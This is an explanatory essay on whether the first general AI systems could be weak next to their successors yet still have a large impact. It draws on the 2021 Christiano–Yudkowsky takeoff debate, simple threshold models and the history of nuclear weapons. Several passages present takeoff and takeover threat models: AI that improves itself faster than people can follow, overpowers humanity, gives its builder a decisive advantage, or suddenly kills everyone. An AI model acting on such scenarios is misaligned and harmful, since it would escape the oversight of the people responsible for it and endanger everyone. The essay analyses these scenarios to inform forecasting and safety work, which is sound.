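# Can early general AI systems be weak and still have a large impact?

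## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, unlike a system for a single task such as playing chess. Researchers disagree about how large an effect the first such systems will have. One claim is that the first version of a technology can be weak compared with later versions and still change the world, as the first atomic bombs did. By this reasoning, the first general AI systems might look feeble compared with their successors and still have large effects from the start.

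The claim is only that we cannot tell how much an early general AI system can do now from the fact that it falls far short of its successors. It is not a forecast that early general AI will have a large impact. People who expect little impact can accept the claim and still argue for their view from other evidence, above all the record of past technologies.

### The 2021 debate

The disagreement goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on a blog. Scott Alexander, who read the debate at the time, described it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an April 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention leads to others over decades. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers could build human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's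 own contributions would take it far past human intelligence within a few hours to a few years.

People in the field call this passage, from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, the takeoff. Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He had worked at OpenAI, and by 2021 he ran a nonprofit that studied how to make AI systems do what people intend. He defines a slow takeoff as one with a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So even a "slow" takeoff would bring far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. It is slow only in that a period of very high growth comes before a period of extreme growth. In a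 fast takeoff the middle period is missing, and growth goes, in Christiano's illustration, from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

Yudkowsky answered the essay on 14 September 2021, typing his objections into a chat as he read. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about the labels. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems would transform the economy before the strongest ones existed. Yudkowsky thought this disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to be further in the future. He also rejected the growth curve Christiano had drawn for the fast-takeoff side. He mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* (2026) recalls that before 2018 a "fast" takeoff meant something more extreme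 than the absence of a four-year doubling. It meant that an AI would improve itself within days or months, before anything remotely comparable existed.

Neither man was certain. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten. A slow takeoff would let people test systems a little below human level, see how they behave and involve governments before the situation becomes desperate. In a fast takeoff, people would have to prepare without that experience. The impact of the first general AI systems matters here because a weak and harmless first version would serve as a warning and a trial run.

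The conversations went on through late September, and three other people matter for the argument about first versions. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, often explained Christiano's view to Yudkowsky. Rob Bensinger, who handled communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, often explained Yudkowsky's view to Christiano. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, agreed with Christiano that a sudden leap in algorithms was unlikely, though he expected wildly accelerating progress once AI began to improve AI. Cotra pointed out during the discussion that Shulman thought catastrophe more likely than Christiano did, so the two camps were not simply optimists and pessimists.

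The transcript of the *Takeoff Speeds* exchange appeared on 22 November 2021. Yudkowsky and Cotra posted the next transcript on 25 November, according to the archive of GreaterWrong (2021), a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong. That transcript begins with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussing chess and Go programs, and Christiano complains that Yudkowsky overestimates how big a jump the Go program AlphaGo was. Another transcript followed on 6 December. A separate exchange, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, opens with the question of what we can learn from animal brains about building general AI by making existing systems larger.

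### The argument about prototypes

One argument in the comments under the transcript of 25 November was that history supported Christiano. The earliest steam engines were slow and wasteful and could do little but pump water, and engineers from Savery to Newcomen to Watt had to improve them many times before an engine could even move its own weight. A reply gave its writer's "Eliezer-model", a guess at what Yudkowsky would say. On this view, the first AGI systems would be "pathetic in relative terms", compared with later AGI systems, but their absolute impact would depend on facts of computer science, just as the impact of the first nuclear bombs depended on facts of nuclear physics. Bombs had improved enormously since 1945, but there was "no law of nature" that gave prototypes of every technology about the same impact.

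Those are not Yudkowsky's words, but it was a good guess that they were. In the 6 December transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Bensinger supposes that some reachable algorithm can reason about science as well as a person without enormous computing power. He says that whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and that he does not see what it has to do with the history of ship sizes or bridge lengths. Yudkowsky noted his "strong agreement". Bensinger made the point about prototypes under his own name on 27 September, in a follow-up discussion by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. He conceded that the first AGI systems would be bad compared with later ones. But he said that physics does not depend on what people find impactful, and that a prototype of an aircraft, a nuclear weapon or a general AI will have whatever impact follows from the detailed workings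 of flight, chain reactions or general intelligence.

Cotra had argued the opposite in the same conversations, saying that new things first appear at small scale, as poor prototypes like the Wright brothers' aeroplane. In Cotra's view, they make a big impact only after much investment and research, as commercial aircraft did in the decades after the first flight.

The two sides disagreed partly about whether first versions matter, and partly about what the first version was. For Yudkowsky, the equivalent of Kitty Hawk would come when someone built a general AI. For Christiano, as Cotra explained, it had already happened. She suggested AlexNet, the neural network whose success at recognising images in 2012 set off the boom in such systems, and compared the years since to the decades in which aircraft became an industry. On that reading, the poor prototypes have already been built, and any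 system that counts as AGI will have years of investment behind it. Christiano could therefore agree that the first AGI would have an enormous impact, but he thought weaker systems would have a large impact before it arrived.

Whether the bomb is a good analogy for the first AGI depends on whether AGI will be a different kind of thing from existing AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated Bensinger in the follow-up discussion, asked why AGI wouldn't be regular AI scaled up fairly continuously. He pointed out that nobody expects anything special on the day conventional bombs first become big enough to demolish a football stadium, and that nuclear weapons were different because they relied on new physics. Bensinger answered that he didn't need mysterious new physics because he was reasoning from the known case of humans, whose general intelligence had already transformed the world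 once. Shah was not persuaded that the human brain is a different kind of thing from existing neural networks. If it isn't, the bomb is a poor analogy for the first AGI, though the logical point about prototypes still holds.

### Weak compared with what?

The comment about prototypes concerns relative weakness, which is how far a first version falls short of later versions of the same technology. Nearly every first version is weak in this sense, including those that had a large impact, so we can infer almost nothing from this weakness about absolute capability, meaning what a system can do in the world regardless of what its successors can do.

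A system that is far weaker than a superintelligence may still match skilled people, as Bensinger's imagined first AGI did. He pictured a year in which AI goes from being unable to compete with people at reasoning in the hard sciences to being able to do so, and he said that forecasters should estimate the impact of those systems from what they know about human-level scientific reasoning. A machine that reasons as well as a good chemist would be valuable to every laboratory that could get one. If the first general AI systems instead work at the level of an unskilled beginner, the same method gives a much smaller estimate. So his argument for a large impact depends on an assumption about how capable the first systems are.

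"Weak" can also mean too weak to overpower humanity. Much of the 2021 debate was about the level of capability needed to do that, because Yudkowsky expected AI to reach it and thought that almost everything important depended on what happened then. A system far below that level could still put people out of work or help a criminal do serious harm. Yudkowsky did not deny that weaker systems would have some effects, but he gave those effects little weight. He discussed GPT-3, the most prominent language model of the time, in his response to the *Takeoff Speeds* essay, which he and Christiano used as a shared starting point. He wrote that GPT-3 might in hindsight look like a forerunner, but that it was not transforming society because it was "not over the social-transformation threshold". A threshold here is the level of capability at which some effect becomes possible, and different effects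 have different thresholds.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "weak AI" in a different sense from all of these, for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind but do not have minds themselves. Some writers also call any system for a single task weak AI, however well it performs, but a "weak" general AI is not narrow in this way.

### Which impact, and when?

Bensinger remarked that impact is not a simple physical property. A technology can do damage, raise economic output or shift the balance of power, and it can do one of these without doing much of the others. Christiano defined takeoff in terms of output. Yudkowsky thought output was a poor way to detect powerful AI, since laws and slow institutions can delay or block the use of an invention. He argued that a system that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little when design is no longer what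 holds vaccines up. A system can do damage without legal or institutional approval. Christiano brought in the balance of power when he sketched the fast scenario, in which whoever builds AGI first gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

The period a claim covers matters as much as the kind of impact it describes. Someone who says early general AI will be unimportant in its first two years does not contradict someone who says it will be momentous over two decades. When Bensinger questioned the use of other technologies as evidence, Cotra replied that Christiano agreed AGI would eventually have a high impact, and that the historical cases were not meant to forecast the peak. Bensinger said he hadn't meant the peak either, or the effect over something like fifteen years. The disagreement is about the early period, and he wanted to know how anyone could tell from the small effects of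 other new technologies that the first AGI "and its first successors" would also have small effects.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed a test that separates intellectual achievement from economic output. Yudkowsky proposed that if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, before it had visibly accelerated world growth, this would fit his picture better than Christiano's. Christiano put the chance of an automated proof before sustained world growth of 7% a year at one in three. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 40% to 65%, depending on how much time remained. The forecasts concerned slightly different events, but even Yudkowsky's higher figure was less than twice Christiano's, so a proof before rapid growth could be only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Christiano also said he would not find such a proof very surprising.

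### Where the bar for general AI stands

Which systems count as the first general ones depends on the definition, and definitions differ widely. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, collects several of them in its briefing *AGI*.

| Source of the definition | What a system must do to count as AGI |
|---|---|
| Mark Gubrud, 1997 | Rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence |
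| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Outperform humans, with a high degree of autonomy, at most economically valuable work |
| Google DeepMind researchers, 2023 | At the lowest of five levels, "Emerging", match unskilled people across non-physical tasks |
| METR's own usage | Automate the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that last months |

The Google DeepMind researchers placed ChatGPT and Gemini at their lowest level of general AI. By that standard, the first general AI systems have been in public use for years, and their impact is documented. By METR's standard, the first such system would already do the work of experts for months at a time. It could still be weaker than its successors, but not weaker than skilled people. A small impact would then need a special explanation, such as a very high price or a ban.

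Other definitions of AGI include economic impact. METR cites one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires world economic growth of 10% a year. Under either definition, early AGI could not be economically unimportant, because a system with little economic effect would not qualify.

Bensinger's working notion avoids this. He noted that people can do biochemistry, materials science and particle physics, although none of these existed in the environment in which humans evolved, and AGI is AI that can generalise in the same way. This sets a demanding standard for range but leaves open how well the system performs in each field, how much it costs to run and how quickly people start using it.

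## How can a system be far weaker than its successors and still matter?

A technology begins to change the world when it becomes good enough for some particular use. Suppose that it could have many separate effects. Effect i has a value, v_i, which is the amount by which it changes the world, and a threshold, t_i, which is the capability a system needs to produce it. The value can stand for damage, economic output or a shift in power, provided that we keep to one of them throughout. If people run n copies of a system with capability c, its impact over a fixed period, such as a year, is

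impact = n × (the sum of v_i over all effects i with t_i ≤ c)

This formula doesn't include later versions, so this year's impact would be the same even if someone built a version a thousand times better next year.

Knowing how much weaker a system is than its successors isn't enough to tell whether it will matter. Two technologies, A and B, might both start at capability 1 and mature at 1,000. If A needs a capability of 50 to have its first useful effect and B needs only 0.5, the first version of B has its effect at once, while even a million copies of the first version of A would do nothing.

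Now suppose that both technologies double in capability every year. A goes from 32 to 64 during its sixth year and crosses its threshold on the way. Its capability grows steadily for five years with no impact, and then its impact jumps. A reader of the 2021 transcripts compared this to water, which warms steadily under steady heat and then begins to turn to steam. The reader thought that Christiano and Yudkowsky were talking past each other, since a smooth curve can produce a sudden event. Christiano agreed that this was the right kind of model and said he used more elaborate versions. So someone can accept his smooth curves and still expect a sudden impact, depending on where the thresholds lie.

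### Graded and all-or-nothing technologies

Thresholds can be spread out or bunched together. The table compares three imaginary technologies, each worth a total of 100 when it matures at capability 1,000. The graded one has a hundred effects worth 1 each, with thresholds at 10, 20, 30 and so on. The other two are all-or-nothing, each with a single effect worth 100, but the threshold is 1,000 for one and only 0.5 for the other.

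| Capability | Impact if graded | Impact if all-or-nothing, threshold 1,000 | Impact if all-or-nothing, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 500 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 950 | 95 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When a technology's impact can vary by degrees, people get plenty of warning, because small effects come before large ones. They get no warning of an all-or-nothing technology, because its first version has either the full impact or none.

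Yudkowsky used an artificial bacterium as an example of an all-or-nothing technology. He said that having 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism does not produce 95% of the impact, or even 10%. An artificial cell may spread across a continent, but only once it can copy itself. He used the example to explain why he did not expect AI to affect world output much until it passed a critical point and could bypass the existing economy altogether.

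He thought something similar about GPT-3, which he said had few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", like a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations but is almost worthless economically. Christiano answered that GPT-3 was also "really dumb", and that this mattered far more than the gaps in what it covered. Later experience supports Christiano here, because it shows that a system with gaps can be worth paying for. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), people are taking up generative AI in office work unusually fast, even though a model may answer one question correctly and then get a very similar one wrong.

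Early self-replicating machines could be far weaker than later ones and still be extremely dangerous. Another reader of the transcripts imagined early machines that took a day to double in number. If somebody accidentally made a gram of them, there would be about a thousand tonnes after 30 days, which leaves some weeks to notice and destroy them. A later design that doubled every hour would reach the same mass in 30 hours, leaving people much less time to respond.

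A third commenter compared Yudkowsky's idea of AGI to a steam locomotive with a part missing. People can push it at perhaps 1 km/h, but once someone fits the last part, it accelerates to 100 km/h. Christiano keeps asking when the locomotive will travel at 20 km/h, and Yudkowsky keeps answering that it will pass that speed when it is already at full steam. In this analogy, a 95% AGI is an engine without its pistons, which can go only as fast as humans push it.

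Another commenter in the thread guessed that Christiano would answer that engines do not appear without precedent. If we take a part out of a good engine, we learn what happens when a good engine breaks, but very little about what engineers could build before they knew how to make a good one. The early makers of steam engines built complete engines that worked badly, and customers bought them because they were still useful, which an unfinished good engine is not.

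If many people are trying to improve some measure of performance for profit, they will usually find the small improvements before the large ones and sell what they have in the meantime. Christiano thought that big jumps mostly happened in areas where few people were working, and that those areas were seldom important. He thought this was why human evolution was a poor guide to AI. Yudkowsky restated that argument with an aircraft analogy. Evolution was not selecting for fast flight, so it could produce something like a jet engine by accident, but an industry that profits from speed would build propeller planes first.

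Yudkowsky accepted a weak form of this. He called GPT-3 "a paper airplane" and agreed that biology could not have produced one. But he did not believe that anybody could use the AI equivalent of propeller planes to double the world economy in four years before someone scaled them up to jets. By this stage the two men agreed that weaker forerunners of AGI would exist, but they still disagreed about how much those systems would be worth.

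I think the commercial argument applies only where a poor version can do part of the job, but there it is strong. Nobody would pay for a bacterium that almost copies itself, for example. Language models evidently can do part of the job, so AI seems to come in degrees. Anyone who believes AGI is all-or-nothing has to say that language models are not early versions of it, and some people do.

### Which system counts as the first?

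Suppose that developers release four systems in successive years, with capabilities of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and that the only large effect needs a capability of 50. If "general AI" means any system with a capability of at least 1, the large effect comes two years after the first general AI, and it seems fair to conclude that early general AI is harmless. If the term requires a capability of 100, the first general AI has the large effect as soon as it appears, and it seems just as fair to conclude that early general AI is very important, even though the four systems are the same.

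People who argue about AGI use very different standards for it. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence clearly shows it does, so by their standard the first general systems already exist. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's learning methods might carry over to machines, sets a much higher bar in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He judged that the systems of 2025 were nowhere near passing.

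Like METR's definition, Byrnes's test excludes any system that is weak in absolute terms. Weaker systems that came before one that passes would have had effects too, but those would not count as effects of general AI. Under definitions like these, the claim that the first general AI will have a large impact is almost true by definition, so we can't infer from it how much warning or disruption the weaker systems will bring.

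Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, criticize "human-level intelligence" as a vague and shifting standard. People considered chess a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it. If people raise the standard each time a machine meets it, the first general AI will always be the next system, and a weak general AI can never exist. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also discuss a distinction from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who reserves the term "strict AGI" for a system that nobody could tell from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. In a looser sense, a general intelligence is anything that can handle varied information and respond flexibly to new situations. That would include many animals, such as dogs, which nobody expects to transform the economy.

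Asking about a particular effect is therefore more informative than asking about AGI. For example, how capable an AI must be to run a company alone doesn't depend on what we call the system.

### Where the model breaks down

Capability isn't a single number, though the model treats it as one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine scoring a system by listing every type of cognitive task, giving each a weight and combining the results. One choice of weights might give a score of 3.56, but another equally plausible choice would give a very different score, and nothing would show which was right. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, which has far too many dimensions to reduce to one. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) reach a similar view by looking at how language models are tested. They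 argue that tests of abstract intelligence fail to predict how well a model will summarise a text or write code, and that evaluators should measure how many tasks a model performs and how reliably.

We can fix the model by giving each effect a separate threshold for every ability it requires. Suppose that running a company needs a score of 20 in planning and 20 in persistence. A system with 1,000 in planning and 2 in persistence cannot do it, even if its planning doubles. But if its developers raise its persistence to 20, the full effect appears at once, because its planning was already sufficient. So an uneven system can be far better than people in some respects and still have little impact. A modest improvement in its weakest ability can then increase its impact greatly. As with the locomotive, one part is missing, but here that part may be quite ordinary.

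Multiplying the impact of one copy by n, the number of copies, is also too simple, because the value of extra copies depends on the task. A thousand copies of a system that answers customers' questions may do a thousand times as much as one copy if there are enough customers, but once a system has proved a theorem, more copies do not add to that result.

The model's most serious fault is that it leaves out how other people respond. A threshold depends partly on the surroundings. Yudkowsky pointed out that a driverless car that handles 99% of situations would work perfectly well in a new city with fenced roads and no other cars. Nobody was building such cities, so the car remained nearly worthless. He expected the same of early AI in general. He said there might be a strange period with "half-genius systems running around", but the authorities would still not let them build houses.

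Cotra replied that very large gains could come from industries that face little regulation and do not deal with the public, such as computer research, manufacturing and shipping. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its AI chips, and programmers were beginning to use Codex, an early AI programming assistant. Yudkowsky agreed that Codex could be far more important than the work on chips, because software has many more uses.

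A system's impact also depends on what people do with its output. Yudkowsky asked Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds research on AI risk, to imagine selling synthetic gemstones to people in the Middle Ages. They might pay a lot for the gems, and measured output might rise. But cheaper iron would lead to better tools, which would let people farm more land and feed more ironworkers, so the gain would grow every year. Yudkowsky thought entrepreneurs would mostly sell AI products that resemble the gemstones, because fewer laws restrict them. Two systems with the same first-year sales could therefore have very different effects over twenty years.

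Later versions can also affect the impact of the first, although the formula omits them. A hospital that expects a much better system next year may put off buying this one. A government that fears a rival will get the better system may hurry to build its own. If the successor arrives quickly, the first version is in use for only a short time, which reduces its total impact. A much stronger successor can therefore reduce the first version's impact, even though it doesn't make that version less capable.

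A small impact is therefore hard to interpret. The system may be below the important thresholds, or it may be above them and people have been slow to use it. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, calls the appeal to slow adoption "cope" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He says that the models of the time lacked the abilities for broad economic value outside coding. If he is right, the impact should rise sharply when developers supply those abilities, without a long wait for businesses to adjust.

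### Is there a core of general ability?

Defenders of the all-or-nothing picture need to explain why intelligence should be like a bacterium or a locomotive. They propose a "core of generality", a basic ability that lets a mind pick up almost any skill. On this view, systems without the core may perform many tricks, but they achieve little compared with a system that has it. In terms of the model, nearly all the value comes from crossing one threshold.

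Much of the evidence comes from human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives, but only humans built rockets. Yudkowsky thought the difference came from better brain algorithms, which at some point in our ancestry increased the benefit of a larger brain. Elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours and have not had the same success. Christiano thought the change from chimpanzees to humans came mostly from brain size and number of neurons. Chimpanzees were already about as clever as any other nonhuman animal, and he said that elephants need big brains mostly to operate big bodies. Both accounts fit the facts fairly well. As far as we know, this change happened only once, so it is weak evidence about whether AI developers will find a core of general intelligence or make gradual progress.

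Even Yudkowsky, the most prominent believer in a core, did not rule out weak general AI with some real impact. Tallinn had described his view as a "pit of generality", into which an AI falls once it gets close enough to the edge. Yudkowsky was confident that an AI well above the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann would be over the edge. He was less sure about anything lower, though he thought the edge might even be below human level. But he allowed for a slide of months, or perhaps a couple of years, before the fall. His model allowed for "weird half-able AGIs affecting the Earth for an extended period", though it did not require them.

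*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a later essay on the same question, defends the stricter view that a system either is an AGI or is not, with nothing in between. On this view, systems that are not AGIs are fundamentally lesser and have no truly transformative abilities.

One critic, commenting on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, answers that there is no such all-or-nothing property left for developers to unlock. The critic compares the idea to Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Turing completeness is all-or-nothing, but the threshold is extremely low. Some very simple systems meet it, including one that consists only of a row of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. A threshold can therefore be sharp but too easy to cross to explain which machines are powerful. Another commenter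 takes an intermediate position, that universality is a yes-or-no property which a system acquires when some smoothly improving quantity, such as the generality of its learned rules of thumb, gets high enough. I find this the most plausible form of the idea because it keeps the threshold without claiming that everything before it is a different kind of thing.

Christiano did not feel that GPT-3 was missing a core, and he expected its descendants to "gracefully glide up" to human level. Yudkowsky said that if systems like GPT-3 stopped improving until somebody invented a new architecture, this would favour his view that human intelligence is something qualitatively new. Developers have since improved GPT-3's descendants greatly. They also added new training methods, so a defender of Yudkowsky's view could still argue that something new was necessary, but the overall course of events looks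 more like what Christiano expected.

Byrnes has given the fullest recent defence of a core. He accepts that language models are impressive but denies that they have such a core. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. The design of the brain must fit in a fairly small genome, and people have used that one design to invent farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He concludes that a simple, very general algorithm exists and that nobody yet knows how it works.

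He expects that somebody will, and that the results will come with little warning. He guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models need millions of person-years of research to make the same progress. He also guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. On this account, early general AI would have almost no impact while it was weak, because it would exist only briefly in somebody's laboratory and nobody would put it to use before it had become extremely powerful.

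Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which remained unresolved despite a million-dollar prize. His point that rewards do not guarantee quick discovery is fair, but suitcases are weak evidence about an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on research.

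A critic who replied to *Foom and Doom 1* argued that a simple core would not necessarily arrive quickly. Much of what makes modern language models work is also simple, and an expert could explain it in about 30 pages, yet getting from the idea to present systems took many years of research. I think this is the best objection to Byrnes's timetable. It is compatible with his claim that a core exists, and it suggests that a long series of weak versions would come before a strong one.

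Progress in language models has not changed Byrnes's mind. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* approached him after the abilities of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had come as a surprise, and they discussed brain-like AGI as a qualitatively different next generation. In June 2026 a writer on the same school of thought withdrew the word "plateau" as a description of what the school expects from language models, and compared them to chess engines. Each version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, but no version will take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. This makes the view harder to refute, since progress on the things they are good at would not count against it.

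The leading candidate for the missing ability is continual learning, which means continuing to acquire knowledge and skills after training, as a person does in a new job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that developers would not solve within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

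Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that a language model trained to imitate text can adapt within a conversation only by choosing among ideas that its training has already put within reach. A longer conversation therefore does not help when a problem needs an idea far outside that range. He leaves open whether developers could get around this with a program that gathers new data and keeps retraining the model, but says the learning would then come from the retraining and not from the imitation.

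The dispute about continual learning is easier to test than the dispute about a core. If developers add continual learning and systems that struggled with long projects soon manage nearly all of them, the missing ability was something like the last part of the locomotive. If the systems instead improve gradually, on some projects and then on others, continual learning was one more ability that comes in degrees, and the earlier systems were weak versions of the same technology.

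## How weak were the first nuclear weapons, and how much did they change?

The atomic bombs of August 1945 were crude compared with the nuclear weapons of the 1950s, yet each wrecked a city. They therefore became the standard example of a weak first version with a large impact. But how weak they were, and how large their impact was, depends on what we measure.

A nuclear explosion's yield is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is that of a million tons. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. Katja Grace calculated in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960. So the first nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful, kilogram for kilogram, as any earlier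 explosive, but the best weapons fifteen years later were about 1,100 times as powerful as the first ones.

### Power per kilogram and per bomb

In *Kilotons per kilogram*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) worked out how wasteful the first bombs were. The Hiroshima bomb weighed 4,400 kg and contained 64 kg of uranium. A kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 17 kilotons if every atom in it splits, so the bomb's 15-kiloton explosion used up less than one kilogram, or about 1.3% of the uranium. The blast scattered the rest.

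The Nagasaki bomb used its fuel more than ten times as efficiently as the Hiroshima bomb, splitting around 15% of its 6.2 kg of plutonium. But its power per kilogram of total weight was almost the same, because it needed a heavy metal sphere, a ballistic case and 2,400 kg of conventional explosive to squeeze the plutonium. How much the weapons improved in the three days between the bombings therefore depends on whether progress is measured by fuel use or by power for the weight a bomber had to carry.

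Later designs added nuclear fusion, which releases about three times as much energy per kilogram of fuel as fission does. The weapon designer Theodore Taylor, whom Wellerstein cites, put the highest yield-to-weight ratio achieved at about 6 kilotons per kilogram. Most modern weapons fall well short of that. The American W-76 warhead yields 100 kilotons and weighs 164 kg, a ratio about 180 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its designers gave up some efficiency to make it small enough for one missile to carry several, and missiles had become accurate enough that nobody needed a bigger warhead.

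Yields grew even faster than power per kilogram. *Megatonnage of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, a chart from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb, 21 kilotons for the Nagasaki bomb and 25 megatons for the largest bomb the United States ever deployed. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb, with about 3,300 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

It did not have 3,300 times the effect, however. A blast wave spreads out in every direction, so its energy has to fill a volume, and volume grows with the cube of distance. To do the same damage twice as far away, a bomb needs eight times the energy. The handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* gives this as a scaling rule: the distance at which a burst produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield. The area inside that distance grows with the square of the distance, and so with the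 two-thirds power of the yield:

area ratio = (yield ratio)^(2/3) = 3,300^(2/3) ≈ 220

The Soviet bomb could therefore do the same blast damage as the Hiroshima bomb about 15 times as far away, over roughly 220 times the area. The same rule explains why armies lost interest in giant bombs. Ten 100-kiloton warheads wreck about twice as much ground as a single one-megaton warhead with the same total energy.

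The number of American bombs also grew, from 2 at the end of 1945 to 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949 and 299 in 1950, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*. Over those five years the average yield rose only from about 20 kilotons to 32, so nearly all the growth in the arsenal's explosive power came from building more bombs of a similar kind. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to a Pentagon fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010).

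| Measure | 1945 | Later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per kilogram, compared with TNT | 4,500 times | 5 million times (1960) | about 1,100-fold |
| Yield of one bomb | 15 kilotons | 50 megatons (1961) | about 3,300-fold |
| Area that one bomb can wreck by blast | that of Hiroshima | 220 times as large (1961) | about 220-fold |
| Bombs in the American stockpile | 2 | 31,255 (1967) | about 15,600-fold |

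On any of these measures the first version was weak by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

### Seven thousand years in power, little or nothing in cost

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI for which Grace wrote, examined the bomb as part of a wider study of sudden jumps in technology. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the Nagasaki bomb, which it treats as the first nuclear weapon, with earlier explosives, from gunpowder to the best chemical explosive before 1945. Assuming a steady percentage rate of improvement, the power per kilogram of the best explosive had doubled about once every 600 years. The Nagasaki bomb raised it by eleven or twelve doublings at once, an advance that would have taken about 7,000 years at the old rate.

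The data are thin. The researchers took them from an online timeline and Wikipedia, and left out many explosives between gunpowder and the 1940s. These gaps affect the result fairly little, because every chemical explosive lies within a narrow range close to TNT. When the researchers assumed a straight-line trend, or dropped gunpowder from the data, the jump was still more than 3,000 years. They also compared the weight of the whole nuclear bomb with that of the bare chemical explosive, which makes the jump look smaller than it was.

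AI Impacts concluded that nuclear weapons had brought no clear progress in explosive energy per dollar, but said that the evidence was weak. It estimated that one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, over the first nine bombs gives $111,000 per ton. The same energy cost about $5,600 from ammonium nitrate and about $10,500 from TNT.

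The evidence for this cost comparison is very weak. The $16,800 figure depends on a story that the pilot on the Nagasaki mission told an admiral, just before take-off, that the bomb cost about $25 million. The count of nine bombs comes from a question-and-answer website. The prices of ordinary explosives come from congressional hearings at the time of the First World War and leave out the bomb case, the fuse and other parts, so conventional bombs cost more than the comparison suggests.

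The $111,000 figure also depends on which bombs we count. Spreading the same $20 billion over all the megatons in the 1950 stockpile gives about $2,100 per ton, before adding the cost of making the later bombs. AI Impacts estimated about $400 per ton for a 2013 plan to build or refurbish 3,000 weapons. Judged by cost, then, the bomb looks rather like the Wright brothers' aeroplane. The first version was an expensive way of doing what people could already do, and the large savings came after years of investment, as we would expect from Cotra's account of new technologies.

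Nobody at the time chose the atomic bomb for its price, but cost and output limited how many bombs the United States had, and it could not do a great deal with two bombs, or nine. So energy per dollar is a relevant measure, though one reader of the debate has objected that people went looking for a measure that makes the first bombs seem ordinary, when what mattered was that physics allowed the bomb at all.

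### Which jump do people mean?

Yudkowsky had used the bomb as an analogy for AI long before 2021, and Grace thought that readers often misunderstood him. When engineers pile up uranium, very little happens until the pile reaches a critical mass, the amount at which each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. Past that point, the reaction grows far faster than people can respond. Yudkowsky thought AI might be similar. Adding intelligence would do little until the AI could improve itself, and then improvements would lead to more improvements faster than people could follow.

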